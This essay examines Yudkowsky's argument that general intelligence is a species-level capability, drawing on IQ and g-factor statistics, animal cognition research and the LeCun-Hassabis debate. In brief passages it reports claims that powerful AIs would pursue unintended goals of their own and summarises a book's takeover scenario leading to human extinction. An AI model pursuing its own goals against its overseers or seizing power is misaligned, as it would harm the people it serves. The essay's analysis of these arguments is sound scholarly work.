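# General intelligence as a species-level capability, and what it means for estimates of superintelligence risk

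## The claim and the argument built on it

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), "intelligence" commonly means either what IQ tests measure, which varies from person to person, or what humans have and mice lack. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, holds that people who have IQ in mind when they think about advanced AI will greatly underestimate what it could do, and therefore how dangerous it could be.

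Yudkowsky (2008) made this argument in a short section of *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* headed "Underestimating the power of intelligence". The chapter came out in an Oxford volume on global catastrophes, but Yudkowsky (2006) had a draft ready by the end of August 2006, and remarked in it that the technical literature contained virtually no discussion of global risks from AI.

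General intelligence, as he uses the term there, is the human capacity to handle a wide range of mental tasks that other species cannot make sense of. It is a difference between species, and people in every known culture have it. The g factor is a statistical factor that summarises why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Yudkowsky regards the correlations behind g as a solid experimental result, though he thinks their interpretation is controversial, and he accepts that test scores correlate with outcomes such as lifetime income. But everyone whom g ranks belongs to a species far more intelligent than lizards, and he likens the ranking to millimetre differences in height among giants. He concludes that anyone who mistakes g for general intelligence will "tremendously" underestimate what AI could do, both good and bad.

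Yudkowsky argues that people make this mistake because they don't notice what everyone has. An anthropologist returning from a newly contacted tribe would not excitedly report that its members breathe air and tell each other stories. People notice how they differ from one another, so the word "intelligence" makes them think of Einstein rather than the human species.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a starving professor with an IQ of 160 and a billionaire chief executive with an IQ of 120, a pair that seems to show that intelligence counts for little in the world. He grants that enthusiasm, social skill, education, musical talent and rationality all help people succeed, but points out that these are all things a brain does. No chimpanzee is a chief executive or a professor. He thinks replacing Einstein with a master of politics such as Otto von Bismarck would not help, because both are outstanding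 humans.

He treats the saying that intelligence is no match for a gun in the same way. People invented guns, having started out without effective claws, armour or teeth. The saying sounds sensible if "intelligence" means Einstein and the gun already exists. He makes the same point about the idea that intelligence is no match for money, since mice do not use money. Finally, he criticises the picture of AI as mere book learning, a machine that excels at chess or abstract mathematics. This picture leaves out a machine that is superhumanly persuasive, predicts and manipulates social situations far better than any person, or makes long-term plans no human strategist would think of.

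In *The Power of Intelligence*, a short 2007 MIRI essay, Yudkowsky imagines an observer of the ancient savanna, where predators and prey have fought arms races for hundreds of eons without a winner. Soft creatures with weak fingers appear, and the observer can list good reasons why they will never matter: they cannot cut stone without steel, their bodies do not get hot enough to melt metal, and their fingers are far too large to reach DNA. These reasons are true of the creatures' bodies, but they fail because the creatures build tools and use them to build better ones. Yudkowsky aims the story at people who think that an AI could do nothing interesting over the internet without a robot body.

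In the essay, he also observes, from experience rather than from a study, that the first half-second of association with the word "intelligence" often settles how people react to the idea of machines that surpass humans. If they picture a grandmaster who cannot get a date, the idea seems harmless. He thinks another obstacle is that people find it hard to believe one cause can have many unrelated effects. A promised trip to Mars sounds exciting, but it sounds like a swindle if the same source also promises a cure for cancer and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He replies that one capacity, general intelligence, has already let humans tame fire, cultivate wheat, build aeroplanes and end smallpox.

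Yudkowsky still makes the argument in much the same form. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, along with a set of online answers to readers' questions. In one answer, *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, they concede that charismatic politicians and pop stars often do better than clever people, but reply that by "intelligence" they mean what separates humans from mice, not nerds from jocks. The objection persists too. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) describes a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person answered that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent man in the world, with Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin close behind. Like the comparison between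 the professor and the chief executive, this one is between humans.

### Three terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and act well across many domains, including ones for which its makers gave it no built-in skill. Many people use the term more loosely, for AI that matches humans at most mental work, and no definition is generally accepted. An AI could meet the first definition but not the second, since it might learn very widely and still do most things worse than a person does. Yudkowsky and Soares mostly avoid the term. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), they note that "generally intelligent" might describe an AI with whatever mix of abilities gave rise to human civilisation, an AI good enough that people seriously argue over whether it is smarter than they are, or one so far ahead that the argument is over. They also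 doubt that anyone will be able to say exactly when AGI arrives. Nobody can say exactly when chess programs reached human level, but they had already passed it by the time one could crush the world champion.

In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish "superhuman AI" from "superintelligence". They use "superhuman AI" for an AI that is clearly better overall than the smartest individual humans at solving problems and working out what is true, though top humans may still be better at a few tasks. They use "superintelligence" for an AI so far ahead that neither individuals nor real-world groups of people can compete with it in any domain of practical importance.

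An existential risk threatens either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The term comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Because the definition includes lost prospects, it covers catastrophes that people survive. In *Existential risk*, Bloom, Pace and colleagues give permanent global totalitarianism as an example.

### The five premises

Yudkowsky wrote the section as running prose and numbered nothing. Laid out step by step, the reasoning from the human advantage over other animals to a high estimate of AI's potential impact has five premises, which together make up the species-level argument:

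1. General intelligence is a capacity that all humans share, and not the thing that IQ tests rank.
2. It is general, and not a bundle of separate skills.
3. It is the source of human power over other species.
4. Machines could exceed humans by a margin more like the one between humans and chimpanzees than the one between Einstein and the average person.
5. Whoever pictures the smaller margin underestimates AI's effects, including its risks.

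Premise 1 rests on an evolutionary argument from earlier in the chapter. If a complex adaptation needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one independently of the rest, then only 1 in 1,024 individuals (one half to the tenth power) will have all ten. Almost nobody would have the working adaptation, so selection would have almost nothing to favour. A gene that is useful only alongside others does not spread until those others are common. Yudkowsky concludes that in a sexually reproducing species, complex machinery with interdependent parts has to be universal. One robin may have smoother feathers than another, but both have wings. If general intelligence is this kind of machinery, then all humans have it, and the differences between people are more like differences in feather smoothness than like having or lacking wings.

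Even if all humans share the same abilities, those could be a hundred unrelated talents rather than one general ability. Premise 2 rules that out. In If Anyone Builds It's *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares point to the peregrine falcon, which dives through the air at 240 miles per hour, and the sperm whale, which dives miles deep into the sea. Humans have gone faster than the falcon and deeper than the whale in metal vehicles they designed, although no human ancestor faced selection for either feat. The skill must therefore have come from learning. Yudkowsky and Soares advise judging generality by how much a creature can learn rather than how much it knows. They compare a newcomer to a town who memorises the route to each shop with one who studies the map. The first may be quicker on the memorised routes, but the second can get anywhere and could even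 help plan another town's streets.

Yudkowsky and Soares treat generality as a matter of degree. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play draughts, whereas a variant of the algorithm that mastered the board game Go also played excellent chess. They say humans are not universal learners, since no unaided person can learn to play chess as well as the best machines. They also admit that they have no way to measure generality, because no mature formal theory of it exists.

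The argument for premise 3 is the one about guns, money and soft fingers. Yudkowsky calls intelligence the foundation of human power, the strength behind all the other human arts. *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same case by comparing Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over thirty years, of which humans won seventy-seven and chimpanzees none. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know what the difference between the two species consists of. They use "intelligence" as a label for a natural phenomenon that nobody yet understands well, and compare it to fire, which people could light and be burned by long before anyone understood combustion.

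Premise 4 extends the argument to machines. In the 2008 section, Yudkowsky supports it by describing a scale on which the range from the village idiot to Einstein is a small dot compared with the distance from amoeba to human. Earlier in the chapter, he describes a map of all possible minds, on which humanity fills one tiny circle and two AI designs may have less in common than a person has with a petunia. The map supports the claim that artificial minds could be very unlike human ones, but it takes a further step to conclude that they could also be far more capable. He adds that AI differs from other technologies because a tall enough skyscraper never starts doing its own engineering. This suggests, though he doesn't say so in that passage, that a machine able to do engineering might improve machines. The premise is about what machines could do and includes no date. In their later answers,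 Yudkowsky and Soares expect that AI will probably at some point have whatever lets humans, but not chimpanzees, build rockets and cities, and that it will at some point surpass humans.

But they do not think their conclusion about danger needs the full margin. The takeover story in their book begins with AIs only slightly smarter than people, and they call superintelligence "plausibly overkill" for causing human extinction. A reader could therefore reject premise 4 as stated and still accept much of their case.

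Premise 5 shifts the argument from machines to the people who make forecasts about them. Someone who imagines a very good chess player or mathematician will conclude that such a machine could do rather little in a world full of guns, money and institutions, while someone who imagines the gap between humans and chimpanzees will ask which of those things would still protect anyone. Yudkowsky's chapter cites a 1996 experiment by Barrett and Keil that suggests how hard it can be to stop picturing a machine as humanlike. Their subjects heard stories about "Uncomp", a superintelligent computer whose sensors and effectors covered every square centimetre of the Earth. When they retold the stories or answered questions about them, many spoke as if the computer were in one place and did one thing at a time. Subjects who heard the same stories about God did so even more. The experiment tested how people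 imagine such a machine acting, not how much they think it could achieve, so it bears on premise 5 only indirectly.

A large effect need not be harmful. In the same chapter, Yudkowsky mocks the argument that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities and that the future will therefore be full of giant cheesecakes. He objects, in a passage Nesov and Grognor quote in *Giant Cheesecake Fallacy*, that this reasoning jumps from what a mind can do to what it will do and skips its motives. The same objection applies to inferring catastrophe from great power. Getting from the five premises to a high estimate of existential risk requires a further claim about what powerful machines would try to do. Yudkowsky and Soares make that claim separately, saying that powerful AIs will probably pursue goals of their own that nobody intended.

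### Two meanings of "species-level"

Calling intelligence a species-level trait can mean that it is a species-typical capacity, which every healthy member of the species has, as robins have wings. It can also mean that intelligence is a collective capability, which a population has through its numbers, division of labour and accumulated knowledge. Building a Moon rocket takes a collective capability, since no single human has ever been able to do it.

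The meaning of premise 3 depends on how general intelligence is understood. If it is a species-typical capacity, the premise means that humans got their power from something in each person's brain, and a single machine with much more of it might gain a comparable advantage over people. On the collective reading, a lone human has little power over other species, and humans came to dominate the planet because millions of people learned from one another and from earlier generations. A single brilliant machine would then be comparable to a single brilliant person, and it would be better to ask what many machines could do together, with human knowledge already available to them.

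Yudkowsky's wording favours placing the capability in the individual brain. In *The Power of Intelligence* he locates the power to reach the Moon and cure smallpox a few centimetres behind the reader's own eyes. But his evidence consists largely of things that people did together, and he says himself that money exists only because people go on believing in it. If Anyone Builds It's *Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?* is compatible with either an individual or a collective capability. In it, Yudkowsky and Soares refer to whatever quality lets humans build and maintain a technological civilisation, and suggest that human ancestors crossed some threshold after they began to diverge from those of chimpanzees. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, a critique of the analogy, stresses that the great leap in human capability did not come soon after that split. If the delay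 was long, accumulated knowledge could explain part of the leap.

The two readings also imply different tests for comparing a machine with humanity. If power comes from single brains, the natural test is whether the machine can beat the smartest individuals, which is all Yudkowsky and Soares require of a "superhuman AI". Their "superintelligence" must also beat organised groups of people.

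## Differences between people and differences between species

Premise 1 of the species-level argument holds that all humans share general intelligence, and that IQ tests rank people on something else. Part of this follows from how psychologists calculate the g factor. Determining whether a large shared ability exists, and whether it is a single ability, requires evidence from evolutionary biology and animal experiments, which is much more limited.

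### How psychologists get g from test scores

The English psychologist Charles Spearman introduced g in 1904, after noticing that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Their marks in French and English, for example, had a correlation of 0.67, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that one mark predicts the other perfectly. The French mark accounts for about 45% of the variation in the English mark, which is the square of the correlation.

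Spearman proposed that each mark is the sum of a general factor that affects every subject, a specific factor that affects only that subject, and chance. He assumed the specific factors were unrelated, so only the general factor could make two marks correlate. A test's loading is its correlation with the general factor, and in his theory the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, a vocabulary test might have a loading of 0.8, an arithmetic test 0.7 and a picture puzzle 0.6. Vocabulary and arithmetic should then correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, vocabulary and the puzzle at 0.48, and arithmetic and the puzzle at 0.42.

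A psychologist starts with the correlations and works backwards to the loadings. Multiplying the two correlations that involve vocabulary and dividing by the third gives 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, the square of vocabulary's loading of 0.8. The squared loadings are the shares of each test's variance that are shared with the factor (64%, 49% and 36%), so g here summarises about half the variance in the set. With three tests this nearly always works, because three correlations are just enough to determine three loadings. A fourth test makes it possible to check the theory. If its loading is 0.5, it should correlate with the others at 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, and the products 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.42 × 0.40 should all equal 0.168.

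Spearman's own data nearly fit a pattern of this kind, but larger and more varied data sets did not, as the statistician Cosma Shalizi recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007). Psychologists replaced the single-factor theory with models that have several factors, usually in a hierarchy with g at the top. In *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017), a review of the human and animal evidence, Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik say that g typically accounts for around 40% of the variance in people's test performance. They add that g predicts school achievement, job performance and even survival better than specific abilities do on their own.

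If everybody scored 100 points higher on all three tests, the averages would also rise by 100, and each person's distance from the average would stay the same. A correlation depends only on those distances, so vocabulary and arithmetic would still correlate at 0.56. An ability that everyone has to the same degree has the same effect as those 100 points, so g cannot detect it. A thousand copies of one brilliant engineer might be able to build a Moon rocket, but a psychologist who tested them would find no g, because there would be no differences between them to correlate. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* makes the related point that g describes the population sampled and does not measure how general any one member of it is.

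This is enough to justify Yudkowsky's warning against confusing the two. It doesn't show that the shared ability exists, or that it is large compared with the differences between people, because a method that cannot detect the ability gives no evidence for or against it.

### Why people's scores correlate

Shalizi mainly objects to what people infer from g. Factor analysis, the technique that produces it, uses only the correlations between tests, so it cannot identify what causes them. If every test in a set correlates positively with every other, there will always be a general factor on which all of them have positive loadings. Shalizi has his students apply a similar technique to ten attributes of car models, such as price, weight and engine size. The leading factor amounts to the car's size, but it is a weighted sum of the attributes and not a physical part of the car.

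Shalizi also revives a model from the 1910s by the psychologist Godfrey Thomson. Thomson supposed that the mind has a huge number of small, unrelated abilities and that each test draws on many of them at once. Two tests correlate because they happen to draw on some of the same abilities. Shalizi simulated 1,000 people taking 11 tests that drew on 2,766 independent abilities. Only three of those abilities were common to all 11 tests. Factor analysis still produced a general factor that described 48% of the variance, and the scores passed a standard check for whether one factor is enough. When he repeated the simulation 1,000 times with new random overlaps, the general factor described 29% of the variance on average.

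Shalizi argues that the size of g is no evidence for a single common cause, because thousands of independent causes can produce a g of the same size. He allows that a common cause might still exist. He doesn't offer his model as a serious theory of how people think. Its artificial scores fit a single factor too well, passing a check that real IQ batteries fail.

The mutualism model, which van der Maas and colleagues published in 2006, instead proposes that mental processes start out independent in early childhood and then help one another develop. A good memory might help a child learn words, and a larger vocabulary might then make reasoning easier. By adulthood the abilities correlate, even though they have no single common cause. Burkart and colleagues suggest that the model could extend to other species. Bigger brains take longer to mature, which leaves more time for abilities to build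 on each other.

The choice between these explanations matters for premise 1. If g reflects a single physical quantity, such as how efficiently a brain processes information, chimpanzees presumably have some of it too, and the gap between chimpanzees and humans could be a larger version of the gap between two people. If Thomson's model is closer to the truth, there is no such quantity to compare, and studying g would reveal little about what sets humans apart. In people, g correlates with cortical thickness, processing efficiency and, modestly, brain size, but I don't think any of these findings rules out either model.

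### What the universality argument leaves open

Yudkowsky bases his view that a shared ability exists on an argument from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. If an adaptation depends on ten genes and each is present in half the population, almost no one has all ten. If each gene is present in 90% of individuals, only about 35% have all ten, and if each is present in 99%, about 90% do. A complex adaptation therefore works reliably only when almost everyone has almost every part. Yudkowsky also points to evidence that people in every known culture feel joy, sadness, disgust, anger, fear and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions.

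The calculation assumes that the parts are useless without each other. Genes that each add a little on their own can keep varying for a long time, as the genes for height do. Human test scores have a clear genetic component, so the machinery of thought could be universal while working noticeably better in some people than in others. Yudkowsky accepts this, and his example of robins whose feathers differ in smoothness is consistent with it.

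The argument also doesn't establish how many adaptations there are. If a hundred separate mental skills each depended on interdependent genes, each would be universal for the same reason. And something can be universal without being a genetic adaptation. People in every known culture tell stories, but they learn the stories from other people, and much of what humans can do might be universal in that way.

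The largest gap in the argument, which applies to complex machinery, is that it can't show that humans have complex mental machinery that chimpanzees lack. The human advantage might come mostly from having more of something that both species have. Yudkowsky's comparisons support both views. He compares general intelligence to wings and g to smooth feathers, which suggests that they are different kinds of thing. But when he describes g as millimetre differences among giants, or the range from village idiot to Einstein as a dot on a scale that starts at the amoeba, he puts differences between people on the same scale as differences between species and says only that they are far smaller. Either kind of comparison would support his warning about Einstein, but only the one with wings makes general intelligence a different thing from what IQ tests rank.

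### Comparing species with one another

Burkart and colleagues use g for a factor calculated from differences between individuals of one species, and G for one calculated from differences between species. Either can exist without the other. Imagine three species that average 20, 40 and 60 points on a memory test, and the same on a puzzle test. Within each species, memory scores and puzzle scores are unrelated. The species averages correlate perfectly, so there is a G, but no species has a g. Now suppose that in every species the individuals with the best memories are also the best at puzzles, but the species with the best average memory has the worst average on puzzles. Each species then has a g, but there is no G.

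Some researchers doubt that it makes sense to compare the general intelligence of different species. The psychologist Euan Macphail claimed that nonhuman vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, either in kind or in degree. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species*, a 2020 review of his claim, agrees with his critics that without an agreed definition and scale, nobody can say whether such differences exist. It recommends comparing specific capacities that researchers can define and measure.

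One alternative to G is a mind made up of specialised skills, each evolved for one recurring problem. Some food-storing birds have excellent spatial memory but nothing similar in other areas. A digging wasp measures a hole before placing its larva and prey in it, and if it is interrupted at any point, it has to restart the whole sequence. If all animal minds were like this, a species that was good at one thing would be no more likely to be good at others.

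In the mid-2000s, Deaner and colleagues combined results from many laboratory tasks into an index of how well each group of primates performs. Great apes typically scored higher than other primates. But laboratory studies cover few species, and a task can be unfair to an animal that sees, moves or feeds differently from those it was designed for.

Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, instead used reports of primate behavior. They searched more than 4,000 articles from a 75-year period for cases of innovation, social learning, tool use and extractive foraging (getting at hidden or embedded food, such as nuts in shells). With published records of tactical deception added, they had at least one report for each of 62 species. Scientists study some species far more than others, so the team adjusted each count for the number of articles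 published on that species.

All ten correlations between the five measures were positive, ranging from 0.51 to 0.74. One component accounted for about 65% of the variance, with loadings from 0.74 for deception to 0.88 for tool use. As Shalizi pointed out, positive correlations alone guarantee a general component, so the evidence here is the strength of the correlations across such different kinds of behaviour.

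Closely related species tend to resemble each other, so the 62 species are not 62 independent pieces of evidence. Reader and colleagues therefore analysed the differences that arose at branching points in the primate family tree, which reduced the component's share to 53%. A single component still appeared when they removed the great apes, whose behaviour observers might more readily call clever. The species scores agreed moderately well with Deaner's laboratory index, sharing 36% of the variance across 18 cases, or 23% after correcting for ancestry.

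Apes scored higher on average than the other groups, but the average scores of Old World monkeys, New World monkeys and prosimians (lemurs, lorises and their relatives) did not differ significantly, so scores do not rise steadily with closeness to humans. High scores seem to have evolved at least four times, in capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes. Reader and colleagues predicted that high-scoring species that seldom use tools would use them when they needed to, and they cite recent sightings of this in the wild. Rooks, which are birds of the crow family, use tools in captivity but apparently not in the wild, which would be odd if tool use were always a separate built-in skill.

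But counts of published reports are a rough measure of ability. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* notes that in an earlier collection by Reader and Laland, three genera accounted for 96% of recorded tool use: chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans, and capuchins. An animal's behavior also depends on its upbringing. Burkart and colleagues mention that chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not. Local traditions may therefore explain part of a species' high count. Reader and colleagues accept that separate skills could have evolved together and produced the same correlations, though they regard shared general processes as the simpler explanation.

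In 2014, MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds on two self-control tasks. Performance differed widely between species, but because both tasks tested self-control, the experiment provides little evidence about whether species that do well in one area also do well in others.

Of these studies, Reader and colleagues' gives the best evidence for a G among primates, and I find it fairly persuasive. It suggests that primate species differ in some broad ability, which makes it more plausible that humans have a great deal of that ability. But the study didn't include humans, so it doesn't show where we would fall. Reader and colleagues suggest that human g might reflect general processes inherited from the ancestors we share with other primates. They also warn that their correlations are between species, not individuals, and that human intelligence may depend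 heavily on language or on something else that only humans have.

### General factors within other species

Burkart and colleagues find robust evidence for g in mice, where it typically explains 30% to 40% of the variance in test performance. If g were what makes humans powerful, one would expect mice to have a weak g or none. The usual battery includes a maze, a smell discrimination task and a water maze that tests spatial memory. In one experiment, mice with higher g were also better at working out by exclusion what an unfamiliar item meant and at searching a complex maze efficiently. Training working memory raised mouse g, mainly by improving selective attention. Researchers have done fewer such checks in primates, which matter most for the comparison with people.

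The primate samples are small. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee and colleagues (2009) tested 22 cotton-top tamarins, a South American monkey, on 11 tasks and found a g. They thought such work was needed because it was unclear whether correlations between primate species had the same kind of cause as human g. An earlier study of 30 rhesus macaques had found a factor that explained 48% of the variance in six tasks and declined with age.

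Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals*, concluded that support for general intelligence in animals is relatively weak. They thought researchers had relied too heavily on techniques that compress many measurements into a few factors, so they examined the correlations between pairs of tasks. The average of 555 correlations was 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. Squaring the average gives a shared variance of about 3%.

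Their figure conflicts less with the earlier ones than it seems to. If *n* tests all correlate with each other at *r*, the first component's share of the variance is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) ÷ *n*. Five tests that correlate at 0.185 give a share of 35%, which is within the range that mouse studies report. Five uncorrelated tests would give 20%. For a given *r*, the share shrinks as tests are added, so a share of 40% requires an average correlation of only 0.20 with four tests but 0.34 with 11. Percentages from studies with different numbers of tasks are therefore not directly comparable, and a g that explains 35% of the variance can reflect quite weak correlations.

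Cognitive tests can correlate weakly in people too. *Cognitive Test Scores in UK Biobank* describes a health study in which nearly half a million British adults took short tests of reasoning, memory and reaction time. The ten correlations between five tests range in size from about 0.11 to 0.39 and average 0.18, almost the same as in Poirier's animals. Nobody takes this as evidence that humans lack g. Short tests measure people imprecisely, which weakens correlations.

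Animal tests have the same problem, probably to a greater degree. *The repeatability of cognitive performance* (Cauchoix et al., 2018) combined 44 studies of 25 species to measure repeatability, the share of variation in performance that reflects lasting differences between individuals. For some kinds of task, it was only 0.15 to 0.28. If two tests each have a repeatability of 0.28, even a perfect relation between the underlying abilities would produce a correlation of about 0.28. An average correlation of 0.185 could therefore come from a strong g in some species, or equally from a weak one in studies with better tests.

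Later studies have had mixed results. A 2020 analysis of pheasants, *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits*, found weak correlations between four traits, some of them negative, which a general factor should not produce. *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024) reports such a structure. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* (2024) found a common factor in dogs, but treats it as only a statistical construct until further tests show that it reflects general intelligence. One reason for this caution is that different tasks can test the same ability. Many animal tests require the subject to link a cue with a reward, as *General cognitive performance declines with female age* notes, so an animal that is good at this one kind of learning could seem generally intelligent.

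The boldest claim is that nearly every animal with an organised nervous system has a g. In *Possible evidence for the Law of General Intelligence in honeybees (Apis mellifera)*, Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment on learning in bees. The bees learned to link colours or smells with sugar, then to reverse the link, and then to avoid a combination of two cues that each meant a reward on its own. A general factor accounted for 47% of the variance in the bees tested with colours and 52% in those tested with smells. These figures come from three tasks and effective samples of about 29 and 21 bees, which the original experimenters had considered too few for the purpose. Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues call independent replication crucial.

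They compare their result with a large analysis of human data, in which the general factor accounted for 46%. If the bee figures hold up, honeybees have as strong a g as people by this measure, but nobody would conclude that a honeybee is as intelligent as a person. The size of g measures how closely differences in abilities are correlated within a species, and seems to have little to do with how much the species can do. I think this supports premise 1 better than the evolutionary argument does, and it doesn't depend on the bees, since comparing mice with humans shows nearly the same thing.

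### One human advantage or several

Herrmann and colleagues compared humans and apes directly in 2007, which avoids extrapolating from other primates. They gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 two-year-old children. Some tasks were about the physical world, such as remembering where a reward was, telling which of two amounts was larger, or choosing a suitable tool. Others were social, such as learning a solution by watching someone, following a person's gaze, or understanding what a person was trying to do.

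Burkart and colleagues report that the children and the chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, and better than the orangutans, while the children did better than both apes on the social tasks. If humans had a single general advantage that was already at work by the age of two, the children should have been ahead of the chimpanzees on the physical tasks too. In a later analysis of 15 of the tasks, Herrmann's group found no single g in either species. The scores of individual chimpanzees fell into two clusters and those of the children into three, one of them social.

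Hopkins and colleagues later reported a general intelligence factor (g) in chimpanzees, with a heritability of about 53%. They gave 99 chimpanzees slightly modified versions of 13 of the tasks, leaving out the social learning task among others. The results remained stable when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. Whether researchers find g in chimpanzees may therefore depend partly on which tasks they include and how they analyse the scores. Human IQ batteries usually don't test social understanding, and Burkart and colleagues say its relation to general ability in people is poorly understood.

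The experiment is a limited test of the human advantage, because two-year-olds cannot do most of what makes humans unusual. Adults would beat any chimpanzee at a great many physical problems. A small and quite specific early advantage in learning from other people could grow into a large and very general one, because children go on to learn physics, farming and toolmaking from those who already know them. That would fit the view that human power comes from accumulated culture better than the view that each human brain contains a much stronger all-purpose problem solver.

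Some researchers object to measuring other species against humans. In *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, Juliane Bräuer and colleagues argue that using human intelligence as the benchmark gives a narrow, human-centred view of how minds evolved, and that researchers should also study abilities in which animals outperform people. This seems right to me for a theory of animal minds. But the species-level argument is about which species ends up with power over the others, which is a reason to single out the abilities that gave humans that power, whatever they are.

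On present evidence, g and G are separate measurements but may share some causes. Primate species do seem to differ in some broad ability, and a brain property that varies slightly among people could vary much more between people and chimpanzees. Premise 1 is compatible with this possibility if it means only that ranking people reveals little about what the whole species can do. The evidence doesn't establish the stronger claim that general intelligence is entirely different from what IQ tests rank. It also doesn't establish that humans have one advantage over chimpanzees rather than several. The best direct comparison, which tested very young children, suggests that humans have an early lead in dealing with other people but not in dealing with objects.

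## Whether intelligence is general or a collection of narrow skills

Premise 2 of the species-level argument holds that humans have one general ability rather than a bundle of separate skills. In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that people use the term for human-level intelligence, which he considers highly specialised, and that their sense of being general is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*.

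LeCun's main example was chess, which he said people play terribly compared with machines because they have too little memory to search the tree of possible moves. Hassabis replied that it was amazing people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Both points can be true, because LeCun was talking about how well people perform and Hassabis about how many kinds of activity they can take up. A person could learn many trades and still do each of them worse than a purpose-built machine.

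Hassabis also argued on theoretical grounds that human brains and today's large AI models are approximate Turing machines. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program if it has enough time and memory. He said that in theory an approximate Turing machine can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning to solve.

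### Humans as specialists

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out his side at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as moving around and making sense of what they see, and that people feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. In their view, Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it is not hard to write a program that plays far better. Some animals navigate by echolocation, which people cannot do at a high level.

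One reply to Hassabis is that it is far from obvious that brains are approximate Turing machines, and that even if they are, people with finite memory, time and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

This is equally true of people, chimpanzees, wasps and every computer that anyone will ever build, so it doesn't show that humans are less general than they seem when compared with other animals. Hassabis's theoretical argument has a similar weakness. An ordinary laptop is also an approximate Turing machine, but it won't learn chess or anything else until somebody gives it a program that can learn. Premise 2 requires only that people can learn far more kinds of things than other animals can, using abilities that the different kinds of learning share.

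Perfect generality is impossible. Suppose someone picks a long random string of characters and publishes its hash, a scrambled version that is easy to compute but, if the method is secure, practically impossible to reverse. A tiny program that stores the original string can recover it at once, but even the most capable mind could not do so without inspecting the program or tricking its author. The program's advantage at this one task has no bearing on whether humans learn more widely than chimpanzees.

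Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace AGI as a goal with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. They think a good definition has to describe something achievable, be consistent, and let people measure progress. They reject Hassabis's definition of AGI, a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task humans can do, as inconsistent because a list of human tasks isn't general.

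They acknowledge that their definition does not specify what makes a task useful, and they regard that choice as largely separate from their argument. But if one system learns languages faster and another learns engineering faster, nobody can say which is more adaptable overall without deciding how much each task counts.

The proposal is also more ambitious than LeCun's podcast remarks might suggest. A machine that could learn to beat people at everything they do would have general intelligence in Yudkowsky's sense and go well beyond what many people mean by AGI. LeCun and his co-authors reject the word "general" but do not deny that such a machine is possible.

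They disagree with many AGI researchers about how to build it. They expect a system that concentrates on one domain to beat a system that has to cover many. Their example is AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, and they doubt that an AI that also had to fold laundry could match it. When a broad system performs well, they attribute this to specialised parts inside it. Some language models, for example, route each query to a subset of their parameters. But a system made of specialists can still be general if it can choose the right specialist or train a new one. The authors themselves describe the human brain as a system of systems.

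### What the no-free-lunch theorems assume

LeCun's paper relies on the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorems show that any two search methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, with each problem counted equally. Hassabis accepts that the theorems impose a practical limit.

For example, a machine might see three zeros and have to predict whether the next digit is a zero or a one. If all sequences of four digits are equally likely, then 0000 and 0001 are equally likely, and the machine will be right half the time whether it predicts that the pattern will continue or break. Random guessing would do just as well. The machine can't learn to do better because past digits in this world carry no information about future ones.

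The no-free-lunch theorems count every conceivable problem equally. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, points out that the universe has regular physical laws, so the tasks that arise in it are not a uniform sample of all conceivable problems. The theorems therefore don't rule out a learner that does well at almost everything anybody would want to do in this world, only one that beats all others in every conceivable world.

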